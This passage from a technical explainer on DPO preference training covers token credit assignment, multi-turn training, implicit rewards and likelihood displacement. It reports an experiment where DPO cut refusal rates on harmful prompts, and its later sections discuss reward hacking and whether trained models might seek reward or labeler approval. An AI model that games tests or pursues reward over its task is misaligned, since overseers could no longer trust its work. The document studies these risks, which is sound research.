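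That interpretation fits the data, but the experiment is weak evidence for anything special about DPO. In the appendix, a model trained with PPO showed a similar pattern, where two beams helped and more hurt. The theory also predicts this, since PPO and DPO target the same optimum. Both results would also fit a simpler explanation, that moderate search finds better text and excessive search finds odd text.

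A label for a whole response can determine only a limited amount. Suppose the preferred response in the earlier worked example, with $\beta = 0.1$ and log-ratios of +2 and −1, has two tokens.

| | First token | Second token | Sum | Margin | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | +1.5 | +0.5 | +2 | 0.3 | 0.554 |
| Model B | −1 | +3 | +2 | 0.3 | 0.554 |

Model A begins a response with the first token about 4.5 times as often as the reference model does, and model B only 37% as often, yet they have the same loss on this pair. The gradient multiplies the log-probability gradients of both tokens by the same weight, so it doesn't distinguish between the two ways of dividing credit.

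Only other pairs can settle the matter. If the first token also opens many other preferred responses that continue in different ways, training raises its probability in all of them. The salary result presumably arose in a similar way, because summaries that contradicted their posts tended to lose, whatever else they contained, so training lowered the probability of contradictions in particular. However, even unlimited comparisons of complete responses wouldn't reveal the token rewards. A reward of 4 on the first token and 0 on the second gives the same total as 0 and 4. If two sets of token rewards give the same total for every possible response, they also give the same preferences and the same best policy.

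Yang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Selective Preference Optimization via Token-Level Reward Function Estimation*, still used token log-ratios to choose which tokens to train on. They trained a small model with DPO on part of a dataset and used its log-ratios to score every token in the rest. They then trained other models, some up to 16.8 times as large, on only 30% of the tokens, choosing the highest-scoring tokens in preferred responses and the lowest-scoring in rejected ones. This beat methods that trained on every token. Their loss also dropped the reference model and averaged over tokens, so the scores may not explain all of the improvement.

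Another option is to collect labels for smaller units. *2D-DPO* (Li, He and colleagues, 2024) used GPT-4 to score each sentence of a response for five qualities, such as correctness and clarity, and multiplied each token's log-ratio by the score of its sentence. A 7B Qwen model trained this way had a win rate of 30.3% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, compared with 29.4% for ordinary DPO. The confidence intervals extend about two points in each direction, so the two results are barely distinguishable. In principle, however, sentence scores supply information that a single label for the response lacks.

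### How later tokens shape earlier computation

One token can affect another in a second way, which doesn't involve rewards. A language model computes a set of internal numbers, the *hidden state*, at every token, and the computation at later positions can use these hidden states through the attention mechanism. Training can therefore improve the prediction of token 50 by changing what the model computes at token 10, even though both tokens are fixed in a recorded text.

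Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, wrote this down precisely. Let $\ell_j$ be the loss for the prediction at position $j$, and let $\theta_i$ be the parameters as used at position $i$. (A real model uses the same parameters everywhere, but the notation keeps their uses apart.) The gradient of the total loss over $n$ positions is

$$\nabla_\theta \ell = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \sum_{j=i}^{n} \nabla_{\theta_i} \ell_j$$

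The terms with $j = i$ improve the current prediction, while those with $j > i$ adjust the computation at position $i$ to improve a later one. If these later terms lead a model to compute things it doesn't need yet, Wu and colleagues call it *pre-caching*. Alternatively, the model may compute only what helps with the next token, and the results happen to be useful later as well, which they call *breadcrumbs*.

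To distinguish the two, they used what they call myopic training, which removes the terms with $j > i$. Later positions could still read earlier hidden states, but no gradient adjusted those states to help the later positions.

They first tried this on an artificial task in which preparing ahead helps. The model receives a series of random numbers and usually has only to repeat the current one. With probability $p$, it instead has to output the sum of a sine function of each of the previous ten numbers. Computing ten sines at once is hard for a model with two layers, so it helps to compute each sine when its number appears and keep the result. With $p = 0.3$, the ordinary model had an error of 0.003 and the myopic one an error of 1.03, not much better than the 1.26 from always answering zero. The ordinary model still prepared when $p$ was 0.01, even though any given sine then had about a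 90% chance of never being needed. Its error was 0.096, against 1.10 for the myopic model.

The effect was much smaller on ordinary text. A GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters reached a loss of 3.28 with normal training and 3.40 with myopic training, while a version that couldn't use earlier tokens at all had a loss of 5.33. The myopic model therefore kept most of the benefit of context without being trained to prepare for later tokens. The gap between normal and myopic training grew with model size across Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, so the GPT-2 figure is a poor guide to larger models.

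Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, later found a much larger gap in tiny models trained on children's stories, with a loss of 2.53 for normal training and 3.29 for myopic training. The myopic models had learned parts of speech and grammatical relations about as well as the normal ones, so they lacked something less local than syntax. Rofin and colleagues also identified a third source of features that look like preparation. A model uses the same parameters at every position, so a feature it learns because it helps at one position will also appear at others where it's useless.

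In Google's Gemma 2, the features that mattered mostly for later predictions were less useful for decoding upcoming tokens than the features that mattered mostly for the next prediction. This supports the breadcrumbs explanation, and it means that finding information about future tokens inside a model doesn't show that training put it there to help predict them. How far ahead such information extends seems to depend on the task. According to *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), the computation before a model's first output mostly concerned the next few tokens when the model generated strings from an artificial grammar, but extended much further when it had to find a path.

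None of these experiments used DPO, but the same mechanism operates in DPO training. The DPO loss depends on the log-probabilities of all the tokens in a stored response, and the gradient for the last token flows back through attention to the hidden states at every earlier token, including those in the prompt. DPO doesn't train the model to predict the prompt's tokens, but it does adjust how the model processes them so that the response gets the right probability. Training on recorded text can therefore encourage preparation across the whole text of a training example, on either reading of what the action is.

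In offline DPO, the model learns to prepare for tokens that are already fixed. Its computation at token 10 affects the probability it gives to token 50, but doesn't change which token is there. Similarly, a chess student who guesses the hidden moves of a recorded game will learn to notice threats early, but can't change how the game went.

### A question that pays off two turns later

The loss accepts any stretch of text, so the unit can be longer than one response. In a conversation, where the user and the assistant alternate, a developer has to decide which part to compare and which to treat as the prompt. The usual choice, according to *Regressing the Relative Future* (Gao, Zhan and colleagues, 2024), is to treat everything before the assistant's last reply as the prompt and train only on that reply. The original DPO experiments on dialogue did the same. This makes the assistant's earlier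 replies part of the context, as if somebody else had written them.

A three-turn example shows how much the choice of unit matters. A user wants help with a birthday cake and hasn't thought about allergies. In conversation A, the assistant first asks whether any guests have food allergies, and the user finds out that one can't eat nuts. In conversation B, the assistant suggests an almond cake right away. In both, the user then asks about quantities for 12 people, and finally for the full recipe. The log-ratios below are invented and describe a model partway through training.

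| Turn | Assistant in A | Log-ratio | Assistant in B | Log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Asks about allergies | −0.5 | Suggests an almond cake | +0.5 |
| 2 | Gives quantities | +0.5 | Gives quantities | −0.5 |
| 3 | Gives a nut-free recipe | +2 | Gives an almond recipe | −1 |
| Total | | +2 | | −1 |

Suppose first that the user labels each turn when it arrives. At turn 1 the suggestion looks better than the question because it is already an answer, so the question is the rejected response. With $\beta = 0.1$, the margin is $0.1 \times (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.1$ and the gradient weight is $\sigma(-0.1) \approx 0.475$. Multiplying this weight by $\beta$ gives about 0.048, the strength with which the update lowers the question's log-probability.

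Preference labels for later turns don't teach the model to ask about allergies. DPO needs two responses to the same prompt, and by turn 2 the conversations have diverged, so each later pair has to continue a single history. For example, a pair might continue a conversation in which the user has already mentioned a nut allergy, with a nut-free recipe as the preferred reply and an almond recipe as the rejected one. Training on that pair teaches the model to use information about an allergy once the user has given it.

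Now suppose the user compares the two conversations as wholes, after the party, and prefers conversation A. The margin is $0.1 \times (2 + 1) = 0.3$, and the update raises the log-probability of every reply in A, including the question, with a strength of about 0.043. The model and the texts are unchanged, but the question now becomes more probable instead of less. If the developer trains only on the last turn, the question is part of the prompt, and the update neither rewards nor penalizes the model for asking it.

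When whole conversations are labeled, the update also raises the probability of A's reply about quantities and lowers that of B's equivalent reply, although neither affected the outcome. The two-token example had the same problem on a smaller scale. Here too, finding out which replies mattered takes many more conversations.

### When users and tools are unpredictable

Conversation A won partly because of what the user found out. If no guest had had an allergy, the question would not have helped, and the almond cake might have won. The telescoping sum does not account for this, because it assumes that the same state and action always lead to the same next state.

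The sum is easy to redo for turns. Let $y_h$ be the assistant's reply at turn $h$ and $s_h$ the conversation before that reply. The assistant controls its own reply but not the user's, so the best policy can only take into account the average value of the conversations that might follow. For each turn,

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid s_h)} = r(s_h, y_h) + \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{h+1}) \mid s_h, y_h\big] - V^*(s_h)$$

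The values no longer cancel in pairs, because one turn contributes an expected value and the next turn contributes the value of what really happened. Over $H$ turns, the total reward is

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} r(s_h, y_h) = V^*(s_1) + \sum_{h=1}^{H} \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y_h \mid s_h)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_h \mid s_h)} + \sum_{h=1}^{H-1} \Big(V^*(s_{h+1}) - \mathbb{E}\big[V^*(s_{h+1}) \mid s_h, y_h\big]\Big)$$

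The last sum measures luck. Suppose that after the question about allergies, the conversation has a value of 3 if the user discovers a problem the assistant can solve and 1 if the user has no idea. If both are equally likely, the expected value is 2, so the luck term is +1 in the first case and −1 in the second. This term differs between the two conversations in a pair, so it doesn't cancel when one total is subtracted from the other. The DPO loss has no term for luck, so training attributes luck's effect on the label to the assistant's replies.

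*Building Math Agents with Multi-Turn Iterative Preference Learning* (2024) identifies the same leftover term for models that solve math problems with external tools. The term is zero if the conversation so far fully determines the tool's output, as it does with a calculator. DPO then works for the whole interaction, provided that the sum includes only the tokens the model wrote. The conversation doesn't fully determine the results of a live web search, which can change from one day to the next. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues suggest that DPO on full trajectories could teach web-browsing agents to explore well, but their derivation covers this only where the web responds predictably.

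Shi, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Direct Multi-Turn Preference Optimization for Language Agents*, try to get rid of the troublesome terms by changing the objective. In ordinary DPO, the penalty compares the policy's choices with those of the reference model in each state, so every state has its own normalizing term. Their method, DMPO, instead compares how often the two policies end up in each combination of state and action, with later steps counting for less. This comparison has one normalizing constant for all states. Conversations of different lengths would still contain it a different number of times, so they also divide by a factor that depends on length. The log-ratio at step $t$ of a trajectory with $T$ steps, counting from zero, then has the weight

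$$\phi(t, T) = \gamma^t\, \frac{1 - \gamma^{T-t}}{1 - \gamma^T}$$

where $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the three turns of the cake conversation have weights of 1, 0.63 and 0.30. The opening question now gets the most credit for the preference and the recipe itself the least, which is the reverse of training on the last turn alone. If $\gamma$ is close to zero, only the first turn counts.

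Shi and colleagues report that DMPO did better than existing methods in simulated online shopping, elementary science experiments and household tasks. They also write that, in a changing environment, no loss of this kind can optimize the reinforcement learning objective exactly in general, and that DMPO is an approximation. *SDPO* (2025) argues that the derivation of DMPO wrongly applies the discount twice. Its own method uses a unit longer than a response and shorter than a conversation. It finds the turn where a conversation went wrong and compares a segment of several turns from there with an equally long segment of a better conversation. Because the lengths are equal, the normalizing constants cancel without a correction.

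### Playing the conversation out

REFUEL, the method that Gao and colleagues propose, handles luck by sampling. It works in rounds.

1. The current model holds a conversation with a simulated user, and the procedure picks one of its turns at random.
2. From that point, the model writes two different replies, and each version of the conversation continues to the end.
3. A reward model scores both complete conversations.
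4. Training adjusts the model so that the difference between the log-ratios of the two replies, divided by a step size $\eta$, matches the difference between the two final scores.

Here the log-ratios measure change from the model at the start of the round. Both replies follow the same history, so the normalizing term for that history cancels. Chance variation in the user's responses still affects each score, but the training target is a number rather than a win or loss, and a least-squares fit to noisy numbers approaches their average. In the cake example, REFUEL would try both the question and the immediate suggestion, continue each conversation to the recipe, and learn over many repetitions how much asking is worth with users of this kind.

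Gao and colleagues tested this on conversations of up to five turns, with an 8B Llama 3 model as the assistant and a 70B Llama 3.1 model playing the user. They compared REFUEL with versions of REBEL, a single-turn method. All of them use the same kind of loss, so they differ mainly in where the text came from and which turns they train. The win rates below are averages over the five turns, judged by GPT-4 against the 8B model before this training.

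| Who wrote the earlier turns | Who wrote the compared replies | Turns trained | Average win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dataset | Dataset | Last | 46.7% |
| Dataset | Current model | Last | 51.5% |
| Current model | Current model | Last | 54.2% |
| Dataset | Current model | Any | 54.2% |
| Current model (REFUEL) | Current model | Any | 56.6% |

Training on recorded conversations left the model slightly worse than before. DPO did no better under the same conditions, averaging 45.8%. Having the model generate its own text accounted for most of the improvement, adding 7.5 points with training still confined to the last turn. Crediting earlier turns for the final score added another 2.4 points, but this gain is uncertain because the win rate at a single turn has a standard error of about two points with 500 test conversations.

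The win rates by turn are more suggestive. REBEL with recorded histories and fresh last replies won 60.0% of comparisons at turn 1 but only 48.4% at turn 5. REFUEL won 55.2% at turn 1 and 58.6% at turn 5. A model that gives up some quality early for a better conversation later would produce figures like these, but they don't show what the model did differently at turn 1.

REFUEL gets this longer horizon by generating new conversations in every round, so each of its episodes is a real rollout. Offline DPO can also compare whole conversations, which lets it credit an opening question for a recipe two turns later, but its only evidence about how users answer such questions is the answers already in the dataset.

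## The implicit reward and what it is optimized over

The stored pairs limit what offline DPO can learn about both responses and users. Rafailov and colleagues derived DPO from the RLHF objective, which covers every response the policy could give, but even a large dataset contains only a tiny fraction of them. Hardly any of the responses the model writes after training will match a stored one.

DPO training fits the implicit reward only to labels on the stored responses. The formula for the implicit reward, however, gives a number for every possible response, and users see only the responses the model later writes. A claim about what DPO optimizes could therefore concern any of these three sets of responses.

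### Every policy maximizes its own implicit reward

Every language model, even an untrained one, optimizes its implicit reward, so saying that a model trained with DPO does this is uninformative.

To see why, take any policy $\pi_\theta$ and use its implicit reward, $\beta \log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$, as the reward in the RLHF objective. For a single prompt, a candidate policy $\pi$ then scores

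$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}\right]$$

Both averages are over the same responses, so they combine into one, and the reference model cancels:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi(y \mid x)}\right] = -\beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\pi(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\big]$$

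Since a KL divergence can't be negative, the highest possible score is 0, and only $\pi = \pi_\theta$ reaches it. Rafailov and colleagues note in passing that the optimal policy for the fitted implicit reward is $\pi_\theta$.

The proof does not depend on how $\pi_\theta$ was obtained. Before the first update, the policy equals the reference model, so every implicit reward is zero and the penalty makes the reference model optimal. A model trained on the same pairs with all the labels swapped is also optimal for its own implicit reward under this penalty, and so is a model with random parameters. This holds because each model's implicit reward is computed from its own probabilities relative to the reference model's.

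So we can't infer from the identity whether a model has goals, or what they are. On the stored pairs, training makes the implicit reward rank the preferred response above the rejected one more often, or by a wider margin, which is a narrower result and easier to check.

### One comparison and three responses

Suppose a prompt has only three possible responses, A, B and C, and $\beta = 1$. A labeler has compared A with B once and preferred A. Nobody has judged C. Here are two policies that training could end with.

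| Policy | A | B | C | DPO loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.693 |
| Shift toward A | 0.545 | 0.055 | 0.4 | 0.095 |
| Shift toward C | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.89 | 0.095 |

Both policies make A ten times as probable as B, so they have the same loss. But the policy in the last row produces A, the response the labeler preferred, only a third as often as the reference model did. Its implicit rewards are −1.10 for A, −3.40 for B and +0.80 for C. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the gap of 1.90 between C and A implies that a labeler would prefer C to A 87% of the time, but no data supports this prediction.

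The example also illustrates the identity. The policy in the last row, which drifted to C, maximizes its own implicit reward minus the KL penalty. Its average implicit reward and its KL penalty are both 0.57, for a net of 0. Under the same implicit reward, a policy that always answered C would have a reward of 0.80 and a penalty of 0.92, for a net of −0.12.

Fisch, Zayats and colleagues (2024) prove a general version in *Robust Preference Optimization through Reward Model Distillation*. They assume that no response appears in more than one pair and that the model can adjust each response's probability separately. The DPO loss then approaches its minimum whenever the rejected responses approach zero probability while the preferred ones keep some, however little. Almost all the probability can go to responses that aren't in the data. A larger $\beta$ slows the approach to such a policy but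 doesn't rule it out. The underlying problem is that a single label gives the preferred response a 100% win rate, so widening the gap between the two responses' implicit rewards always lowers the loss.

This result shows which policies have a low loss, but gradient descent might never reach the bad ones. If A, B and C each had a separate adjustable score, an update would raise A's score, lower B's and leave C's unchanged. By the time A was ten times as probable as B, the three probabilities would be about 0.66, 0.07 and 0.28, so C's probability would have fallen. For C to gain as much as it does in the table, an update on A and B has to change C's score too. This happens routinely in a language model because every response depends on the same parameters.

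### Where the probability goes in real models

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) study what they call likelihood displacement, in which DPO lowers its loss while the preferred responses become less probable. Their simplest experiments closely resemble the three-response example. Each prompt contains a statement, and the model outputs a single token to indicate whether it agrees. They briefly fine-tuned three models on the preferred answers, then trained each with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and averaged the results over ten such runs.

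Training the 1-billion-parameter OLMo model to prefer "No" to "Never" lowered the probability of "No" from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, and "Yes" was among the tokens that gained most. When Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and "Maybe", "No" and "Never" were among the tokens that gained. The shift was harmless when Llama 3 8B was trained to prefer "Yes" to "No". The probability of "Yes" fell from 0.99 to 0.03, but the tokens that replaced it were lower-case "yes" and versions of the word with a space in front.

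Why would preferring "No" to "Never" produce "Yes"? A model gives each token a vector and scores the token by multiplying that vector with the current hidden state. The DPO update pushes the hidden state in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. Suppose, to invent a tiny case, that the vectors have two entries, one for negation and one for mildness:

- "No" is (2, 1)
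- "Never" is (3, 0)
- "Yes" is (−2, 1)

"No" minus "Never" is (−1, 1). A step in that direction changes the score of "No" by $2 \times (-1) + 1 \times 1 = -1$, that of "Never" by −3 and that of "Yes" by +3. "No" gains two points on "Never", as intended. But most of what the two words have in common cancels in the subtraction, and the remainder points away from negation. Real updates also change the token vectors, but the paper's theory likewise predicts more displacement when the two vectors are more alike.

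For longer responses, Razin, Malladi and colleagues scored each pair by how similar the model's hidden states are across the preferred and the rejected response. They then trained models on groups of 512 pairs from UltraFeedback, a common preference dataset, with a different level of similarity in each group. The higher the score, the more the preferred responses fell in probability. The number of edits needed to turn one response into the other, which earlier work had suggested as a warning sign, barely predicted this drop.

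Their most worrying experiment used prompts that a model should refuse. Gemma 2B and Llama 3 8B, both already trained to follow instructions, generated two responses to each prompt. A judge model identified refusals, and the researchers labeled a refusal as preferred to an answer that complied. When both responses refused or both complied, a reward model chose the preferred one. Both were refusals in more than 70% of the pairs. DPO on these pairs was meant only to increase refusals, but on the training prompts Gemma's refusal rate fell from 80.5% to 54.8%, and Llama's from 74.4% to 33.4%. The rates fell by similar amounts on held-out prompts.

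Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest similarity scores prevented the fall and raised refusal rates. Adding an imitation term to the loss, which directly rewards a high probability for preferred responses, also prevented the fall but raised refusal rates less. The models had written the pairs themselves just before training, so starting with on-policy data did not prevent the fall.

A fall in the preferred response's probability isn't alarming in itself. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, repeat an argument that the fall is expected whenever SFT has already trained the reference model on the preferred responses. Those responses then resemble samples from the reference model, and the average of $\log(\pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{ref}})$ over such samples is $-\mathrm{KL}[\pi_{\text{ref}} \| \pi_\theta]$,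 which is zero if the two models are the same and negative otherwise. In their experiments, summaries improved at first as this average fell. Razin, Malladi and colleagues also think displacement is often benign in general instruction-following, where DPO has a good record. The refusal experiment is a bad case because probability taken from one refusal can go to a harmful answer.

### When DPO and RLHF have the same solution

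This is consistent with the theorem that DPO and RLHF have the same solution. The theorem explains why a loss without sampling can solve a problem defined over all responses. It requires a reference model that gives every response some probability, as well as the following conditions.

1. Labelers choose as the Bradley-Terry model describes, according to some true reward $r^*$.
2. The network can represent the best policy for $r^*$.
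3. For each prompt, a chain of comparisons connects every response to every other, with enough labels to show how often labelers prefer each one.
4. Training finds the minimum of the loss.

Under these conditions, the loss is lowest when the model predicts the labelers' true preference rates. The implicit rewards of two compared responses then differ by exactly as much as their true rewards do. Because the comparisons connect all responses, this holds for any two of them, so the implicit reward equals $r^*$ plus an amount that depends only on the prompt. Adding such an amount doesn't change which policy is best. By the identity, $\pi_\theta$ is the best policy for its implicit reward, so it is also the best policy for $r^*$, which is the policy RLHF is meant to find.

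In the three-response example, also comparing A with C would be enough to determine the policy. Suppose labelers prefer A to B ten times out of eleven, and A to C just as often. The only policy that predicts both rates gives A, B and C probabilities of 0.81, 0.08 and 0.11, which rules out the policy that drifted to C.

Some experimental evidence also supports this. When Rafailov and colleagues trained models to continue movie reviews positively, the sentiment classifier that labeled the pairs also served as the true reward, so they could measure how well each method solved the RLHF problem. Across 22 training runs with different methods and settings, DPO earned the highest reward for any given divergence from the reference model. It beat PPO even when PPO trained on the classifier's own scores. Since both methods aim at the same optimum, this result probably reflects the difficulty of tuning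 PPO more than any advantage of DPO. Still, DPO came closer to that optimum, which is defined over responses it never sampled.

The movie-review task was narrow, and the reference model had written all the stored responses. For general assistants, the condition about connected comparisons is far from met. The reward model in RLHF has the same gap, because it also learns from a limited set of pairs and has to extrapolate the reward of C. But RLHF then samples and scores C, so developers can inspect or correct the estimate. Fisch and colleagues bring this advantage to offline training. They fit an explicit reward model, then train the policy so that its differences in implicit reward match the explicit ones. Each pair then has a finite target, and the pairs can include responses no labeler has compared. In their experiments, this performed about as well as DPO on unbiased preference data and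 better on biased data.

### When the network can't express the right reward

The condition about what the network can represent is easy to overlook. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that the derivation of DPO treats the probability of every response as separately adjustable. A real network has far fewer parameters than there are responses, so it can express only some implicit rewards. If the true reward isn't among them, DPO settles for

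$$\hat{r} = \arg\min_{r \in \mathcal{R}} \sum_{y, y'} n_{y, y'}\, \mathrm{KL}\big[p_{r^*}(y \succ y')\,\|\,p_r(y \succ y')\big]$$

where $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of implicit rewards the network can express, $p_r$ is the preference rate that a reward $r$ predicts, and $n_{y, y'}$ is the number of times the dataset compares $y$ with $y'$. DPO therefore finds the best compromise for the comparisons that happen to be common in the data.

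They show the danger with an extreme case of three responses whose true rewards are 3, 2 and 1. The policy gives these responses probabilities proportional to $e^{-\theta}$, $e^\theta$ and 1, where $\theta$ is its only parameter and starts at 0. Raising $\theta$ therefore makes the middle response more probable and the best one less probable. Nearly all comparisons are between the middle response and the worst one. Labelers prefer the middle response 73% of the time, and the policy can match that rate only by raising $\theta$. The results below are for $\beta = 10$.

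| | $\theta$ | Best | Middle | Worst | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.33 | 1.97 |
| RLHF | −0.05 | 0.35 | 0.32 | 0.33 | 2.02 |

Here DPO makes the best response less probable and lowers the average reward, even though every label is honest, the data is unlimited and training finds the exact minimum. Poor coverage isn't the cause, since the reference model gives each response a one-in-three chance. RLHF with an accurate reward model moves $\theta$ the other way, because it averages the reward over all the responses the policy would give. If most comparisons had been between the best and middle responses, DPO would have reached almost the same $\theta$ as RLHF.

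A one-parameter model is a great simplification, and nobody knows how far the implicit rewards of an 8-billion-parameter network are from the true reward. The analysis also assumes a large $\beta$, which keeps the policy near the reference model. Gopalan and colleagues offer indirect evidence that the problem matters in practice. Their variant, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number to each response's implicit reward during training, so that the network doesn't have to fit preferences it can't express. They trained Llama 3.1 8B on UltraFeedback and tested it on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice questions. Accuracy was 25.4% before training, 27.1% after DPO and 39.3% after AuxDPO. The gap between DPO and AuxDPO is large, but the extra adjustable numbers could help for other reasons, such as keeping the network from fitting noisy labels.

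### The implicit reward as a judge of new responses

No dataset comes close to connecting all responses through comparisons, so the implicit reward of a new response depends on how the network generalizes. Researchers can test this generalization by using the implicit reward, rather than text the model generates, to predict which of two unfamiliar responses a labeler preferred.

In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) compared implicit rewards with explicit reward models trained on the same pairs. They trained each of three models, with 2 to 7 billion parameters, on one of three preference datasets and tested it on new pairs from the same dataset and from five others. On the same dataset, the two kinds of reward performed about equally well, with the explicit reward ahead in 52% of comparisons. On other datasets, the explicit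 reward was ahead in more than 90% of comparisons, though by a modest margin of about 3% in accuracy on average and 7% at most.

Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, investigated why the implicit reward performs poorly. An explicit reward model computes its score from the hidden state at the end of a response, which tends to reflect meaning. The implicit reward sums the log-ratios of the response's specific tokens, and raising the probability of one phrase can lower that of another with the same meaning. In a simplified case with one-token responses and fixed hidden states, they prove that the trained implicit reward ranks tokens not seen in training no better than chance, whereas an explicit reward model can rank them correctly.

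They tested this by training models to prefer four ways of agreeing with a statement over four ways of disagreeing. Both kinds of reward ranked those sentences perfectly. When the researchers reworded the sentences, the explicit reward was still always right, but the implicit reward was right only about 2% of the time. Random guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so training had led the implicit reward to score reworded disagreement above reworded agreement. This was an extreme test, with only eight training sentences. But for models of 1 to 8 billion parameters trained on UltraFeedback, the implicit reward was also usually less accurate than the explicit reward when GPT-4.1 had paraphrased the test responses or translated them into French or Spanish. On mathematics and code it was at least as accurate, so it doesn't always generalize worse.

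Another of their experiments tests judging responses separately from writing them. A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network of points that visits each point once and returns to the start. Checking a proposed route is easy, but finding one can be very hard. After a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model was trained on pairs of valid and invalid routes, its implicit reward was higher for the valid route in 99.3% of new pairs, compared with 98.0% for an explicit reward model. The same model produced no valid routes when the researchers asked it to write them.

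The implicit reward measures how much training changes a response's probability. If training raises that probability from one in a trillion to one in a billion, the log-ratio is about +6.9, which is a high score, but users will almost never see the response. A response that was already likely can have an implicit reward near zero and still appear often. The responses with the highest implicit reward may therefore have little in common with the ones the model usually generates.

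For the same reason, poor ranking doesn't necessarily mean poor writing. Rafailov and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts, then tested them on news articles. With GPT-4 as judge, DPO's summaries beat the reference summaries 36% of the time and PPO's 26%, even though PPO had used additional Reddit posts in training.

### A better fit and worse responses

In RLHF, over-optimization means that the reward model's score keeps rising while response quality falls. A common explanation is that the policy finds responses that the reward model overrates because they are unlike any in its training data. Offline DPO might seem immune because it never scores a new response.

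Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using three offline losses (DPO, IPO and SLiC) with seven values of $\beta$ for each. GPT-4 compared the results with summaries from the dataset. As the models moved further from the reference model, win rates rose and then fell. With a weak penalty, the 6.9B models were usually at their best after a quarter of the data and then got worse. Repeated passes through the data can't explain this decline, because it began before the models had seen every pair once.

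The decline resembles the one seen in RLHF. The curve $d(a - b \log d)$, where $d$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model, was first fitted to RLHF and also fits the win rates for the offline losses. A simple quadratic in $d$ fits about as well, so the exact formula isn't important. The smallest model deteriorated soonest, and the largest model, when trained with IPO, hardly deteriorated.

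Developers can't rely on training metrics to detect problems. For DPO, neither the loss nor the share of pairs that the implicit reward ranked correctly had much relation to the win rate. This would be expected if training fits the stored pairs while the probabilities of other responses drift. The results come from small models on a single task with an AI judge, but they agree with the refusal experiment, in which the loss fell and the model became less safe.

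### What could a reward-seeker seek?

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner argues that reinforcement learning is unlikely by default to produce agents that want reward itself rather than what the reward was meant to encourage. Some researchers worry that it will. Turner calls such agents reward optimizers, meaning that they reliably choose getting the reward without doing the task (the reward for eating pizza, say, without eating any) over doing the task without the reward. In his account, reward strengthens whatever computations led to the rewarded action, so an agent rewarded for eating pizza may end up wanting pizza. In a note added in 2023, he limits the argument to methods such as PPO, which adjust a policy directly without learning to predict the environment.

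By contrast, the forum post *When is reward ever the optimization target* relays the writer Gwern's view that reward is the target for a broad range of reinforcement learning algorithms, and asks for proofs or experiments that would settle the matter. People who share that view can point to reward hacking, where a model passes a faulty test without doing the task, but this behavior alone doesn't show whether the model's goal is reward or training gave it a habit of exploiting tests.

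Part of the disagreement comes from the word "target", which can refer to what the training algorithm increases or to what the trained model pursues. *Two notions of a goal* makes a related distinction between optimization through learning and optimization through action. In an agent that learns as it acts, both happen at once, but an agent whose training has ended optimizes only through action. In offline DPO, the two are separate from the start, because the model's parameters change only while it isn't acting.

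Turner's essay doesn't cover DPO, but his description of reward fits the weight in the DPO gradient, which only determines how strongly an update changes the network. The model can't choose reward over the task at any point in training, so his test for a reward optimizer can't apply until the model is in use.

If a model trained with DPO did seek reward, the implicit reward would be the obvious candidate, but a strange goal. With the KL penalty included, the model already has the maximum, whatever response it gives. Without the penalty, the goal would be to give the response whose probability training had multiplied the most. In the three-response example, that would be C, which no one wanted the model to give.

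The labeler's approval is a more plausible candidate. If the correct answer wins in every pair, the data fit the goal of answering correctly and the goal of giving whatever answer the labeler would choose equally well. The two goals conflict when a labeler prefers a confident mistake to a hesitant correct answer, and DPO then trains the model toward the mistake. A model could pursue approval without receiving any reward, by estimating what a labeler would have liked. This wouldn't require a goal concerning its own training, and the labeler might have stopped work months earlier.

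A model could also have a goal about the reward in a different stage of training. Olmo 3 Think goes through reinforcement learning after DPO, and in that stage a program or a judge scores its answers, so a reward-seeking model would have an actual reward to pursue. A model might have learned about such scores from its pretraining data, and offline DPO could leave an interest in them intact as long as that interest didn't lead to responses that resemble the rejected ones. This is speculation, and no experiment described here tests it.

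## Whether the model's own actions can affect its offline training

During offline DPO, a model only computes probabilities for texts that already exist. It takes no actions that could earn approval or reward, which suggests that it has no incentivized episode.

### The argument for an empty episode

Applied to offline DPO, Carlsmith's definition of the incentivized episode gives the following argument.

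1. An action's incentivized episode extends only as far as the gradients are causally sensitive to its consequences.
2. Each DPO gradient depends on the stored texts, their labels, the reference model, $\beta$ and the current parameters.
3. Developers fix everything on that list except the current parameters before the first update.
4. The model in training takes no action that could change any of it.
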